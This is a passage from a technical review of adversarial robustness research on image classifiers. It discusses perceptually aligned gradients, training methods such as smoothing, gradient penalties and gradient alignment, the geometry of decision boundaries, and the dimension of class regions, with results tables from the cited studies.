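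Ilyas and colleagues instead hold that these directions correspond to patterns that differ between the classes in real photographs. Shamir and colleagues regard the two accounts as complementary and associate off-manifold directions with non-robust features, but the accounts disagree about whether the directions correspond to such patterns. Ordinary training on images filtered by a robust model produced a fairly robust network, which supports Ilyas and colleagues. The dimpled manifold model does not obviously explain this improvement, because the filtered images still leave plenty of perpendicular directions for shallow dimples. Shamir and colleagues also say their main open problem is why perturbations transfer between different networks. Shared features in the data would explain this transfer.

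A more direct test would run PGD on a robust network but restrict it to off-manifold directions. If adversarial training only deepens the dimples, the attack should succeed with perturbations that are slightly larger than the training budget and look like noise. If training has removed most of the network's off-manifold sensitivity, as Srinivas and colleagues suppose, the attack should need a much larger perturbation or fail.

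## Which ways of training produce the effect

Tsipras and colleagues compared standard models only with adversarially trained ones, so their images could not show whether robustness alone produces the effect or adversarial training is necessary. Later researchers varied the training method and examined the perturbed images or gradients again. If robustness off the data manifold is the cause, as Srinivas and colleagues argue, any training method that provides it should produce the effect.

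### Random noise instead of an attack

In *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?*, Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2019) made targeted perturbations for three ImageNet classifiers: a standard model, an adversarially trained one and one that uses randomized smoothing. The smoothed classifier used a ResNet-50 that Cohen and colleagues had trained on images with added random noise (standard deviation σ = 0.5), without any adversarial attacks.

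The score of a smoothed classifier is an average over all possible noisy copies of an image, so nobody can compute its gradient exactly. Kaur and colleagues estimated it from N = 20 copies:

(1/N) · Σ ∇ₓ zₜ(x + uᵢ)

Here uᵢ is the noise in copy i, and zₜ is the network's score for the target class before the softmax. PGD took 300 steps with an ℓ2 budget of 40, the same budget Tsipras and colleagues used on Restricted ImageNet.

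The perturbed images resembled the target class for both robust classifiers but not for the standard one. Kaur and colleagues drew many of the starting images and target classes at random, so they are unlikely to have picked only the best examples, but they judged the resemblance by eye. They also tried a smoothed classifier whose training did include attacks, and its perturbed images looked about the same even though its certified accuracy is much better.

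Therefore, neither the perturbed images nor the gradients require solving a min-max problem during training, which counts against the conjectured link with GANs. However, Kaur and colleagues did not test whether blends of the perturbed and original images also look plausible.

However, the smoothed classifier's network was trained on noisy images, unlike the standard one, and PGD also averages its gradient over noisy copies of the input. Using one copy per step instead of 20 made the images only slightly less developed (a terrier had fewer ears), so heavy averaging at each step is not essential. Averaging a standard network's gradients in the same way would show whether training on noisy images is essential.

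The amount of noise also affected the pictures. With σ = 1.00, PGD tended to paint a single, coherent object of the target class, while with σ = 0.25 it scattered features of that class across the image. This is probably because noise hides small details first. A pattern of contrast a that covers n pixel values stands out from the noise by a ratio of

a√n / σ

Raising σ from 0.25 to 1.00 divides this ratio by four, so a pattern with the same contrast has to cover 16 times as many pixel values to stand out equally well. At the higher σ, a whole dog may still stand out even if a single eye does not.

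### Very small training budgets

Aggarwal, Sinha and colleagues (2020) reduced the perturbation budget of adversarial training in *On the Benefits of Models with Perceptually-Aligned Gradients*. They trained the same architecture on CIFAR-10 with ℓ∞ budgets from 1/255 to 8/255 and measured accuracy under a ten-step PGD attack.

| Training budget | Clean accuracy | Under attack, 4/255 | Under attack, 8/255 |
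|---|---|---|---|
| None (standard model) | 90.88% | 0.01% | 0.00% |
| 1/255 | 90.95% | 34.33% | 4.53% |
| 2/255 | 90.88% | 50.76% | 14.41% |
| 4/255 | 89.79% | 61.28% | 27.30% |
| 8/255 | 87.25% | 73.99% | 47.37% |

Under an untargeted attack with a budget of 32/255, the standard model's images only became noisy. For the adversarially trained models, including the one trained with the smallest budget, 1/255, the images often resembled another class. A cat turned into a dog, a frog into a deer and a truck into a car. The input gradients of all these models also followed the objects in the images.

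The effect can therefore appear without any loss of clean accuracy, and in a model that fails almost completely at the usual test budget of 8/255. *Adversarially robust segmentation models learn perceptually-aligned gradients* (2022) cites this result as evidence that perceptually aligned gradients, whose patterns people recognize as relevant to the class, do not guarantee robustness. This is right for a budget of 8/255, but at 4/255 the model trained with the smallest budget still classified about a third of the images correctly, while the standard model misclassified almost all of them. The experiment therefore shows that a little robustness is enough for the effect, but it does not show that the effect can occur without any.

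### Penalizing the size of the gradient

Ross and Doshi-Velez had found in 2017 that a penalty on large input gradients made perturbed digits look like other digits. Such penalties had not produced competitive robustness on ImageNet until Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba (2024), in *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients*, trained a Swin-B vision transformer with the loss

0.8 · L + 1.2 · (ε/s) · ‖∇ₓL‖₁

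where L is the ordinary loss, ε is 4/255 and s = 0.225 converts ε to the scale of the network's inputs. The last factor is the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries, so the penalty estimates the damage an ℓ∞ attack would do from a single gradient at the unaltered image.

The table gives accuracy under AutoAttack on ImageNet.

| Training | Clean | ℓ∞ 1/255 | ℓ∞ 2/255 | ℓ∞ 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
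| Standard | 84.19% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Gradient penalty | 77.78% | 72.04% | 66.20% | 51.58% |
| Adversarial (three PGD steps) | 77.20% | 72.46% | 67.38% | 56.12% |

The gradient penalty took 63% as much computing time as adversarial training. On CIFAR-10, a smaller network's accuracy under attack with a perturbation budget of 8/255 was 39.60% with the penalty and 42.05% with adversarial training. Its clean accuracy was about eight points higher with the penalty.

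Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues checked that the penalty had not merely obfuscated the gradients. They attacked the penalized model with perturbations made for the adversarially trained one, and its accuracy was 63.59%, compared with 54% when PGD used the penalized model's own gradients. If those gradients had been uninformative, the transferred perturbations should have lowered accuracy more than PGD did. AutoAttack also includes an attack that uses no gradients, and doubling the steps in its other attacks changed the result by only 0.02 points.

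The penalty works only if the network's activation functions are smooth. A penalized ResNet-50 with ReLU reached 6.82% robust accuracy, but replacing ReLU with GELU, a similar function without the sharp corner, raised this to 30.00%. With adversarial training, the same change made a difference of only one percentage point. Training with the penalty requires the derivative of a gradient, and the slope of ReLU jumps from 0 to 1, so small adjustments to the weights do not reliably reduce the penalty. This may explain why earlier attempts on ImageNet gave disappointing results.

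The gradients of the penalized and adversarially trained models looked similar, and both were concentrated on the edges in the photograph. For both models, the correlation between gradient strength and edge strength (on logarithmic scales) was 0.56, compared with −0.45 for the standard model. Perturbations of size 4/255 also resembled the original image for both robust models, but they were too small to show another class. The digit images in Ross and Doshi-Velez therefore remain the more direct evidence that a gradient penalty produces the effect.

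Long paths may also be less reliable with this method, because the penalty applies only to unaltered images. The two robust models had gradients of similar size on those images, but along the direction of an attack, gradient size and curvature rose faster for the penalized model, even within 4/255.

### Scoring the gradients

All these comparisons rely on people judging images by eye. In *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, Srinivas and colleagues used a numerical score instead, which let them track how the score changed as they varied the strength of each training method. They trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 with four methods: adversarial training with an ℓ2 budget, training on noisy images, a gradient penalty, and a penalty on how much noise changes the output. They repeated the training with ten random seeds.

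Their reference is a diffusion model, a generative network that has learned to remove noise from images. If D(x, σ) is its estimate of the clean image behind x at noise level σ, then

∇ₓ log p(x) ≈ (D(x, σ) − x) / σ²

This quantity, called the score, is the direction in which x becomes a more probable image. Srinivas and colleagues used σ = 0.5 for CIFAR-10 and 1.2 for a 64 by 64 version of ImageNet. They chose these values because the resulting scores looked best, but before comparing any classifiers. They then used LPIPS, which compares how another network, AlexNet, responds to two images, to measure how similar a classifier's gradient was to the score.

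They also measured how much each classifier's output changed under noise along the data manifold and away from it. They used an autoencoder to estimate 128 on-manifold directions at each image. As training put more weight on robustness, the networks passed through three regimes.

| Regime | Sensitivity off the manifold | Sensitivity along the manifold | Accuracy | Similarity to the score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
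| Weak robustness | High | High | High | Low |
| Bayes-aligned robustness | Low | High | High | Highest |
| Excessive robustness | Low | Low | Falls steeply | Falls again |

With little or no robust training, the networks were more sensitive to noise off the manifold than along it. Stronger training first reduced only the off-manifold sensitivity, and the gradients became more similar to the score. Past a certain strength, it also reduced sensitivity along the manifold, where the differences between classes lie. A network that hardly reacts when a cat's face changes into a dog's cannot tell cats from dogs, so its gradient shows little of what distinguishes them. The pattern was the same across the training methods on CIFAR-10. With adversarial training on the smaller version of ImageNet, the similarity to the score also rose and then declined.

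In a separate experiment, Srinivas and colleagues placed a letter A above or below each MNIST digit. The letter was always the same, so it revealed nothing about the class. A standard network was already less sensitive to noise on the letter than to noise on the digit, and the difference was much larger for an adversarially trained network. This supports their claim that robust training suppresses sensitivity to uninformative parts of an image in particular.

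LPIPS, the similarity measure, is only a stand-in for human judgment. It matches human comparisons of photographs well, but here it is used to compare gradients. The score is also an imperfect reference because it describes how to make the whole image more probable, including the background, whereas in theory the background cancels out of an optimal classifier's gradient. Srinivas and colleagues acknowledge that they used the score because the optimal classifier is unknown.

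More robustness is therefore not always better, even apart from the loss of accuracy. Aggarwal and colleagues found a similar peak in two practical tests. In the first, they trained networks on photographs of house numbers and tested them on MNIST digits. Accuracy was 54.0% for the standard model, 76.0% for a training budget of 1/255, 77.3% for 4/255 and 69.3% for 8/255. In the second, they used networks trained on bird photographs to draw a box around the bird. The box was accurate enough 60.4% of the time with a standard model, 77.9% with the smallest of three training budgets and 69.9% with a budget four times as large.

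The best strength may depend on how the gradients are used. Kaur and colleagues got the most coherent objects with the largest amount of noise, although that much noise makes a smoothed classifier less accurate. They judged images produced by many gradient steps, whereas Srinivas and colleagues scored gradients at unaltered images. A classifier that responds only to large shapes might have a blurry gradient at the first step and still produce a complete object after many steps.

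### Training for aligned gradients directly

If robust training leads to aligned gradients, training for aligned gradients might also lead to robustness. Ganz, Kawar and Elad (2023), in *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?*, tested this with a loss that includes no attack:

L + λ · Σₜ [ 1 − cos( ∇ₓ zₜ(x), g(x, t) ) ]

For every class t, the second term of the loss uses the cosine to compare the gradient of the class score zₜ with a prescribed direction g(x, t). The cosine does not depend on the gradient's length, so the loss controls each gradient's direction but does not directly control its length.

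Nobody knows the correct directions, so Ganz and colleagues tried three simple choices of the form g = r − x, which points from the image x to a representative r of class t. The representative was an arbitrary training image of that class, the average of all its training images, or the training image nearest to x in a sample from the class. When r is the class average, r − x is the gradient direction of an RBF classifier that uses the average as its template. The loss trains a deep network to match that direction at the training images.

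Their fourth choice uses a diffusion model:

g(x, t) = ∇ log p(x | t) − ∇ log p(x)

The first term makes the image more probable as a member of class t, and the second makes it more probable in general. Their difference is the optimal classifier's gradient, in which an uninformative background cancels out. Diffusion models estimate these terms only for noisy images, and Ganz and colleagues had to choose a medium noise level. With too little noise, the two terms are almost identical, and with too much, their difference has little to do with the image.

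Large targeted perturbations against the resulting classifiers showed features of the target class, even though the loss specified gradients only at the training images. The table gives the accuracy of a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack.

| Training | Clean | ℓ2 0.5 | ℓ∞ 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 93.61% | 0% | 0% |
| Aligned with one image per class | 79.46% | 46.63% | 13.50% |
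| Aligned with class averages | 81.41% | 47.25% | 11.24% |
| Aligned with nearest images | 80.65% | 42.12% | 7.51% |
| Aligned with a diffusion model | 78.56% | 55.39% | 23.97% |
| Adversarial, ℓ2 0.5 | 86.79% | 60.82% | 19.63% |
| Adversarial, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 82.49% | 56.57% | 37.59% |

Raising λ made the target class more visible in the perturbed images and made the model more robust. With a vision transformer, alignment with a diffusion model gave 61.02% accuracy under the ℓ2 attack, compared with 42.99% for adversarial training. On STL, which has only 5,000 training images, the figures were 65.96% and 46.04%. But adversarial training is known to do badly in both settings, and the best CIFAR-10 models reach about 85% under this ℓ2 attack. On Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes, alignment raised accuracy under an ℓ∞ attack only from 0% to 5.50%.

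Adding the alignment term to adversarial training also helped. With TRADES, a variant that explicitly balances clean accuracy against robustness, it raised accuracy under the ℓ∞ attack from 43.54% to 45.78% and also improved clean accuracy.

AutoAttack is a fairly strong test of these claims. An attack tailored to this training method could lower accuracy further, but a drop of about seven points, like the one a tailored attack caused on the RobustBench leaderboard, would leave most of the 55.39%. On five of the seven other attacks that Ganz and colleagues ran, their model did better than the one adversarially trained with an ℓ2 budget. Several of these attacks only add noise, blur the image or reduce its contrast, so they show that the robustness is broad but are weak evidence of how the model would hold up against a determined attacker. In a more demanding test, which doubled the ℓ2 budget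 to 1.0, accuracy was 30.43% for the aligned model and 18.81% for the adversarially trained one.

It is less clear that resemblance to the target class causes the robustness. Pointing every "frog" gradient at one arbitrary photograph of a frog worked about as well as using the class average. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues instead aligned the gradients of likely classes with a map of the image's edges, which is the same for every class and so gives no information about how to make a dog look like a bird. The network still reached 35.02% accuracy on ImageNet against perturbations of size 4/255, about 60% of what adversarial training achieved. Smooth gradients that follow the objects in an image may therefore account for much of the benefit. Training toward smooth but meaningless directions would help separate the two explanations.

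The diffusion model results also do not fully separate alignment from robust training. The model's directions describe the best way to classify noisy images, so a classifier that learns them learns something similar to what randomized smoothing provides. The simpler directions avoid this problem, and they give weaker results that are still far better than those of a standard model.

Ganz and colleagues also trained a small network on two classes of points along a straight line in a plane. With standard training, the decision boundary ran close to the line, much as the dimpled manifold model predicts, and accuracy under attack was 0%. Training the network to align each gradient with the direction to the nearest point of the target class moved the boundary away from the data and raised accuracy under attack to 75.5%.

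### Features that classes share

The length of adversarial training matters as well as the method. Robust accuracy on new images often peaks partway through and then declines, while accuracy on the training images keeps rising. In *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training*, Wei, Guo and Wang (2025) connect this decline with features that several classes share, such as the wheels of cars and trucks.

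A network's score for class i is a sum over features j of gⱼ(x)·W[i, j], where gⱼ(x) is the strength of the feature in the image and W[i, j] is its weight for the class. For each class, Wei and colleagues averaged these products over perturbed test images, which gives a list Aᵢ of how much each feature contributes. They then added up the similarities between classes:

CAS = Σ max( cos(Aᵢ, Aⱼ), 0 ), over all pairs with i ≠ j

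A high CAS means that the network relies on the same features for different classes. CIFAR-10 has 90 ordered pairs of different classes, so the highest possible CAS is 90. Wei and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 variant for 200 epochs (passes through the training data) with three ℓ∞ budgets. The table gives CAS, with robust accuracy in parentheses.

| Epoch | Training budget 8/255 | Training budget 12/255 | Training budget 16/255 |
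|---|---|---|---|
| Tenth | 16.7 (36.9%) | 15.6 (29.8%) | 14.4 (23.8%) |
| Most robust | 25.6 (47.8%) | 18.9 (38.7%) | 17.5 (31.3%) |
| Last | 9.0 (42.5%) | 8.7 (34.1%) | 8.4 (28.1%) |

The network first learned shared features and later lost most of them. With perturbations of up to 8/255, the turning point came around epoch 108. Wei and colleagues attribute this to the training labels, which assign all the probability to one class. A wheel raises the scores for both "car" and "truck", and on a picture of a car the higher truck score increases the loss. Early in training, the wheel still helps overall because it rules out cats and frogs. Once the loss is low, the network can reduce it further by relying on details that only cars have. Heat maps of a few examples fit this account. When the network was most robust, it focused on the whole car, including the wheel, but by the end of training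 it focused only on the roof.

They also analyzed a problem with three classes, in which each class has one feature of its own and shares another with each of the other classes. Every feature that is present has mean μ and standard deviation σ. With a simplified loss and an ℓ∞ training budget ε, the best weights are proportional to

μ − 2ε for a class's own feature, and μ − 2ε − σ/√π for a shared one

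or zero if the second expression is negative. With μ = 1 and σ = 0.5, a budget of 0.1 gives weights in the proportion 0.80 to 0.52. At a budget of 0.2, the proportion is 0.60 to 0.32, and above 0.36 the shared features drop out. Yet Wei and colleagues proved that keeping some weight on them makes the correct class more likely to beat any given rival under attack.

The evidence that forgetting shared features causes the decline in robustness is mostly correlational. The network also memorizes its training images during the same period, which could cause both the forgetting and the decline. However, training with softened labels, which assign some probability to similar classes, preserved the shared features and largely prevented the decline.

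Shared features could also influence which class a perturbation moves toward. The difference between the scores for "truck" and "car" is

Σⱼ gⱼ(x) · ( W[truck, j] − W[car, j] )

A feature with equal weights for both classes cancels out. A perturbation from car to truck can therefore leave the wheels alone and change only the parts that differ, whereas a perturbation from car to frog has to replace nearly everything. An untargeted attack should therefore tend to end in a class that shares many features with the original. In the experiments of Aggarwal and colleagues, the cat that became a dog and the truck that became a car fit this pattern, but the frog that became a deer fits it less obviously.

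This link is still a conjecture, because Wei and colleagues studied robustness rather than large-budget perturbations. An easy test would be to perturb the same photographs using the network from the most robust epoch and the network from the last epoch. If the conjecture is right, the earlier network should more often turn an image into a related class and keep the features the two classes share, while the later network should add isolated details that belong to a single class.

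## Measuring decision boundaries and the regions behind them

When a perturbation turns a picture of a dog into a bird, the final picture doesn't show where along the way the model's answer changed, or what else the model would call a bird. To find out, researchers have measured how far away the decision boundary is, how much it bends, which classes lie behind it and how much of image space each class takes up.

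### Fifty ways across the boundary

An ordinary attack finds one way across the boundary. Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026), in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, searched for up to 50 from each image, all at right angles to one another. For each new perturbation δ, the search minimizes

1 / L(x + δ) + κ‖δ‖₂

where L is the loss for the correct class and κ sets how much the length of the perturbation counts. The perturbed image must get a wrong answer, its pixel values must stay between 0 and 1, and δ must be perpendicular to every perturbation found before it. The first perturbation is therefore close to the shortest way across, and each later one is close to the shortest way that remains.

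Measuring along random directions would reveal little about the nearest boundary, because in a space of 3,072 dimensions a random direction usually meets a flat boundary at more than 50 times the shortest distance, if it meets it at all. A shorter distance to the boundary in a given direction also indicates that the network relies more on that direction. *Hold me tight! Influence of discriminative features on deep network boundaries* (2020) describes a network trained on artificial data in which only one direction separated the classes. The boundary was much closer in that direction than in any other.

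Paiton and colleagues used 100 CIFAR-10 test images, ten from each class. They compared a standard ResNet-50 with a robust one (ℓ2 training budget 0.5) and did the same for the larger WideResNet-70. The table shows the share of the 100 images whose boundary is further away than a given ℓ2 distance, calculated from their ResNet-50 accuracy figures.

| ℓ2 distance | Standard, first direction | Standard, tenth direction | Robust, first direction | Robust, tenth direction |
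|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 54% | 88% | 95% | 100% |
| 0.25 | 2% | 11% | 88% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 0% | 0% | 72% | 96% |
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 40% | 81% |
| 2 | 0% | 0% | 3% | 19% |

For a typical image, the nearest boundary is a little over 0.1 away in the standard network and between 0.5 and 1 away in the robust one. These distances are upper limits, since a better search might find shorter ones.

The boundary is still close compared with the size of the perturbations that produce recognizable images of other classes. For such perturbations on CIFAR-10, Tsipras and colleagues used an ℓ2 budget of 4.7. If a path of that length pointed straight at the nearest boundary of this robust ResNet-50, the predicted class would change within the first 21% of the path for 60 of the 100 images. A real path points in a different direction, so it probably crosses later, but most of the visible change is still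 likely to happen after the crossing, inside the new class's region.

Paiton and colleagues also tested random mixtures of the directions they had found. The distance to the boundary grew slowly and smoothly as they included more directions, and it varied less for the robust network. They concluded that misclassified images fill large, connected regions around an image rather than isolated pockets. However, they counted only directions in which the boundary lay within the valid range of pixel values. This excluded up to 60% of the sampled directions for the standard network and up to 40% for the robust one, so the averages omit the directions in which the boundary was furthest away.

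Adversarial training can increase the distance to the boundary under norms other than the one used in training. *Understanding the Decision Boundary of Deep Neural Networks* (2020) reports that, for digits and images of clothing, training against ℓ∞ perturbations also increased the ℓ2 distance.

### How much the boundary bends

The curvature of a circle is 1 divided by its radius, so a large circle bends less than a small one. A decision boundary in 3,072-dimensional space can bend by a different amount in each of 3,071 perpendicular directions. Paiton and colleagues calculated these curvatures for 50 of the images, at ten boundary points per image. The calculation requires second derivatives, which ReLU networks lack at their corners, so they trained networks with a smooth activation function. They also checked their formula on spheres of known radius, where two formulas from earlier research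 gave wrong answers.

The robust network's boundaries were flatter, both near the perturbed images and between pairs of test images. The difference was smaller when the team measured curvature only along random directions. Changing the architecture had much less effect than changing the training method.

A flat boundary makes it more reasonable to apply results for linear classifiers, such as the two-feature example, to a robust network. If the boundary hardly bends, the direction of the shortest path to it also separates the two classes over a wider area. But the gradient can still change direction along the way, even if the boundary is flat where the path crosses it. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* found that the gradient of its more robust model turned sharply at the first PGD step.

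The robust boundaries are also not completely flat. With ten classes, an image has at most nine boundaries between its own class and another. If all nine were flat, an exact search would find at most nine mutually perpendicular directions that cross a boundary, because any direction perpendicular to those nine would run parallel to every boundary. The search found 50 for every image in both networks. Small errors in the search or the limits on pixel values may account for some of the 41 extra directions, but probably not all of them.

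### Which classes lie nearby

Each of the 50 perturbations leads to some wrong class. If robust networks organized images by visual similarity, one might expect a cat to be surrounded mainly by dogs and other animals. Paiton and colleagues found that adversarial training mostly made the neighboring classes more varied. They measured the variety by entropy,

H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

where pᵢ is the share of perturbations that lead to class i. If all of them led to one class, H would be 0. With natural logarithms, the maximum for nine wrong classes is 2.20. The table gives five of the ten classes and the average of all ten.

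| Original class | ResNet-50, standard | ResNet-50, robust | WideResNet-70, standard | WideResNet-70, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 1.56 | 1.97 | 1.53 | 1.41 |
| Deer | 1.41 | 1.98 | 1.55 | 1.80 |
| Horse | 1.63 | 1.78 | 1.65 | 1.95 |
| Bird | 1.72 | 1.59 | 1.69 | 1.63 |
| Ship | 1.74 | 1.39 | 1.78 | 1.77 |
| Average of all ten | 1.52 | 1.70 | 1.59 | 1.66 |

If these are natural logarithms, the robust ResNet-50's value of 1.97 for cats is about what it would be if the perturbations turned cats into seven classes equally often. CIFAR-10 has only five other animal classes, which could give at most 1.61, so some of the cats must have turned into vehicles. The standard network's value of 1.56 is below that maximum, so its cats could all have turned into other animals.

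The evidence for this is fairly weak. Entropy rose for eight of the ten classes in the ResNet-50 but for only six in the WideResNet-70, where it fell for cats. Each figure is based on ten images, and the team trained only one network of each kind.

Even if it holds up, the result is compatible with the finding that robust perturbations show features of other classes, because a perturbation can look meaningful without leading to a similar class. In one example, the robust network classified perturbed boats as cars, and the boats had acquired wheel-like shapes. Paiton and colleagues noted that the robust network seemed to need more meaningful changes even when the two classes had little in common. One of the boats could pass for a car at first glance after a perturbation of length 1.12, while a horse was still clearly a horse after one of length 1.2.

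The method itself also tends to increase the variety of classes found. Suppose the shortest way from a cat to another class is to make its face more like a dog's. The next perturbation has to be perpendicular to that change, so it can't repeat the change, and by the fiftieth perturbation the search has used up the most obvious changes. The fiftieth direction affects the entropy as much as the first, whereas an untargeted attack starts near the first. Still, the result weakens the idea that an untargeted attack must end in a class that shares many features with the original, because a robust network seems to have quite different classes within reach as well.

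### Leaving the data manifold or following it

Crossing a boundary into the region of "bird" does not by itself produce a natural-looking image. Kim and colleagues found that perturbed images stay closer to the data manifold when the model is robust. They estimated the distance as

d(x) = ‖x − dec(enc(x))‖₂

where enc is the part of their generative network that compresses an image into a code (128 numbers for CIFAR-10) and dec is the part that rebuilds it. If the network rebuilt every natural image perfectly and removed everything else, a perturbation pointing straight off the manifold would add its full length to d, and one that followed the manifold would add nothing.

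All perturbations had the same budget, an ℓ2 norm of 6 with pixel values from 0 to 1, or about 28 steps out of 255 per value. The robust models' smaller distances therefore suggest that more of each perturbation ran along the manifold. The classifiers were weak by current standards, with 73.6% clean accuracy for the standard CIFAR-10 model. The accuracy of the distances is also limited by the quality of the generative network.

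Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018), in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, avoided the second problem by making a dataset whose manifold they knew exactly. It contains the letters A to J in 1,000 fonts, randomly shifted, sheared, scaled and rotated. For any perturbed letter, they could search for the nearest image that the same procedure could produce. When the perturbation came from an ordinary attack on a standard network, that image was almost always the original letter. The perturbation therefore left the manifold at nearly a right angle, as expected if the decision boundary is tilted. They found similar results for handwritten characters, using a cruder estimate of the manifold.

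They then restricted the attack to the manifold by perturbing an image's code z instead of its pixels:

max over ‖ζ‖∞ ≤ η of L( f(dec(z + ζ)), y )

Here f is the classifier and ζ is the change to the code. These attacks were harder to carry out but also succeeded. They made recognizable changes, such as removing the tail of an 8 or the collar of a pullover. More training data reduced both the success of these attacks and the ordinary test error, but had almost no effect on attacks that could leave the manifold. Stutz and colleagues concluded that mistakes on the manifold are ordinary generalization errors, which an attack finds faster than a random test would.

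An adversarial example must keep the true label of the original image. Stutz and colleagues define the true label by the data distribution, so the original class must still be the most probable one for the altered image. A large-budget perturbation that turns a dog into a convincing bird fails this condition and is therefore not an adversarial example by their definition.

They raised the same objection to the artificial problem that Tsipras and colleagues had used to show a conflict between robustness and accuracy. In that problem, the weak features together are more reliable than the strong one, so when an attack reverses the weak features, the input really is more likely to belong to the other class. The objection is sound for that problem, but for photographs it oddly implies that an image everyone sees as a dog could count as a frog if faint pixel patterns were reliable enough.

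Adversarial training does not remove the errors on the manifold. Xiao, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Adversarial Robustness Against On-manifold Adversarial Examples*, similarly used a generative network to attack a robust ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. The classifier's accuracy was 80.72% on clean images and 50.18% under ordinary PGD, but only 8.51% when the attack perturbed the generative network's latent code. Training against latent-code attacks raised accuracy under them to 26.66%, but accuracy under ordinary PGD was then 3.21%.

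The budgets of the two attacks are not comparable, because a small change in the code can alter many pixels. Xiao and colleagues therefore also ran attacks that had the same ℓ2 budget but were restricted to certain directions in pixel space. A standard network's accuracy was 12% when the attack could use only the 500 directions in which the training images vary most, and 22% when it could use only the 500 in which they vary least. Directions with large variance count as "on the manifold" here, as they do in *Adversarial Vulnerability as a Consequence of On-Manifold Inseparibility* (2024), so being on the manifold is a matter of degree.

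The failure of robust models on the manifold fits the theory of Srinivas and colleagues that robust training mainly removes sensitivity to changes off the manifold. This failure also means that a perturbation along the manifold can look natural and cross a robust model's boundary while the picture still shows a dog, so looking natural is not enough to show that the class has changed.

An attack can also use a generative network to keep its images natural while it approaches a boundary. *NatADiff* (2025) describes a method that guides a diffusion model toward the boundary between two ImageNet classes. For 12 pairs of classes, plots showed the resulting images clustered between the real images of the two classes. Such plots reduce thousands of dimensions to a few and distort distances, so Paiton and colleagues measured boundaries in the original space.

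### The region a network assigns to a class

Everything so far concerns the surroundings of natural images. Salvatore and colleagues instead sampled a network's whole perceptual manifold for a class, counting every image that the network assigns to the class with a probability above 0.9. For each sample, they

1. draw every pixel value at random between 0 and 1, which gives an image of pure noise;
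2. change the image along the gradient that raises the probability of the class;
3. set any value below 0 or above 1 back to the limit;
4. repeat steps 2 and 3 until the probability exceeds 0.9.

Strictly speaking, such a region has as many dimensions as the space around it. The network's output changes continuously, so a tiny change in any direction keeps the probability above 0.9. What differs is how far the region extends in each direction. Salvatore and colleagues summarized this with the participation ratio,

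PR = (Σ λⱼ)² / Σ λⱼ²

where the λⱼ are the variances of the samples along perpendicular directions, chosen so that the samples are uncorrelated between them. Suppose there are three directions. With variances of 4, 4 and 0, the ratio is 8² / (16 + 16) = 2. With variances of 9, 1 and 0, it is 10² / (81 + 1), or about 1.2, because nearly all the variation is in one direction.

A class of photographs can have a low ratio and still contain faint patterns in thousands of other directions. For example, a set of images with a variance of 1 in ten directions and 0.001 in each of the other 3,062 has a ratio of about 17.

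The second measure estimates dimension by comparing each sample's distance to its nearest neighbor with its distance to the second nearest. On a line, the second neighbor is more than twice as far away for half of the samples. In 20 dimensions, this is true for about one in a million. For samples from a circle, the participation ratio is 2 but the neighbor method gives 1. In high dimensions the neighbor method needs more samples than anyone could collect, so its estimates for networks are lower limits.

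| | Dimensions of the space | Participation ratio | Neighbor method |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, natural images of one class | 3,072 | about 10 | about 20 |
| CIFAR-10, standard model | 3,072 | about 3,060 | at least 500 |
| CIFAR-10, most robust models | 3,072 | about 250 | at least 150 |
| ImageNet, natural images of one class | 150,528 | about 20 | not measured |
| ImageNet, standard model | 150,528 | over 130,000 | not measured |

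The link between greater robustness and lower dimension held across 18 CIFAR-10 models, although nobody had trained them to produce it. The average squared distance between a sample and the noise it started from was about 600 (a distance of about 24) for the regions with the lowest dimension, and close to zero for standard models.

Most samples looked like noise, even for robust models. One network with 43.21% robust accuracy had participation ratios between 1,397 and 3,016, and none of its samples were recognizable. A network with 60.04% robust accuracy produced a recognizable dog and horse, from regions with ratios of 307 and 289 respectively. One with 71.07% produced a horse (ratio 140), a dog (133) and a deer (80). On ImageNet, samples from the more robust models showed textures and parts of objects. Salvatore and colleagues judged these images themselves, whereas other researchers have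 asked people to classify images that robust models made from noise.

Samples with a lower dimension can still vary in different ways from photographs. The main directions of variation in the most robust models' samples overlapped with those of natural images only slightly more than expected by chance. Natural images contain much more coarse structure than fine detail. Robust models' samples came closer to this balance without reaching it, while standard models' samples had equal amounts of both, like static.

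### What the dimension estimates depend on

The participation ratio partly reflects the starting points. A tiny change is enough to make a standard network classify a noise image as a cat, so each sample is almost the same noise it started as. A million images of pure noise would give a ratio of about 3,063, nearly the same as the 3,060 measured with a million samples. If sampling started from photographs instead, the standard network's samples would be photographs with invisible changes, and their ratio would be about as low as that of natural images.

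The figure of 3,060 mainly confirms that the "cat" region passes close to almost every noise image. This is an important fact about the network, but the measured distances show it more directly. For robust models, the samples have to move much further and lose more of their starting noise, so the ratio is more informative about the region itself.

An earlier study did not depend on noise in this way and found a different trend. *What does a deep neural network confidently perceive?* (Fort, Cubuk and colleagues, 2022) took random flat slices through the space of images and searched each slice for an image of a given class. In ordinary space, a line and a plane usually meet, because their dimensions add up to three, while two lines usually miss each other. Similarly, in an image space of 3,072 dimensions, a slice of d dimensions usually meets a region of at least 3,072 − d dimensions. If slices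 of 50 dimensions contain an image confidently classified as a cat about half the time, the cat region has an effective dimension of about 3,022.

For a standard ResNet on CIFAR-10, every class's region had more than 3,000 dimensions, which agrees with the later result. But Fort and colleagues concluded that better and more robust models have higher-dimensional regions. Two of them, Fort and Ganguli, later worked with Salvatore on the study that found the opposite.

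The two results may both be right, because they concern different kinds of robustness. Fort and colleagues tested robustness to corrupted data, such as noisy or blurred images, and Salvatore and colleagues tested robustness to attacks. A network has to accept more images as cats to recognize cats in corrupted photographs, but to resist attacks it must not classify a photograph of a dog as a cat when only a faint pattern has been added. The measures also differ, since a slice can meet a region far from its starting point, while gradient ascent from noise tends to find nearby parts.

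### How a convincing path can lead into a region of noise

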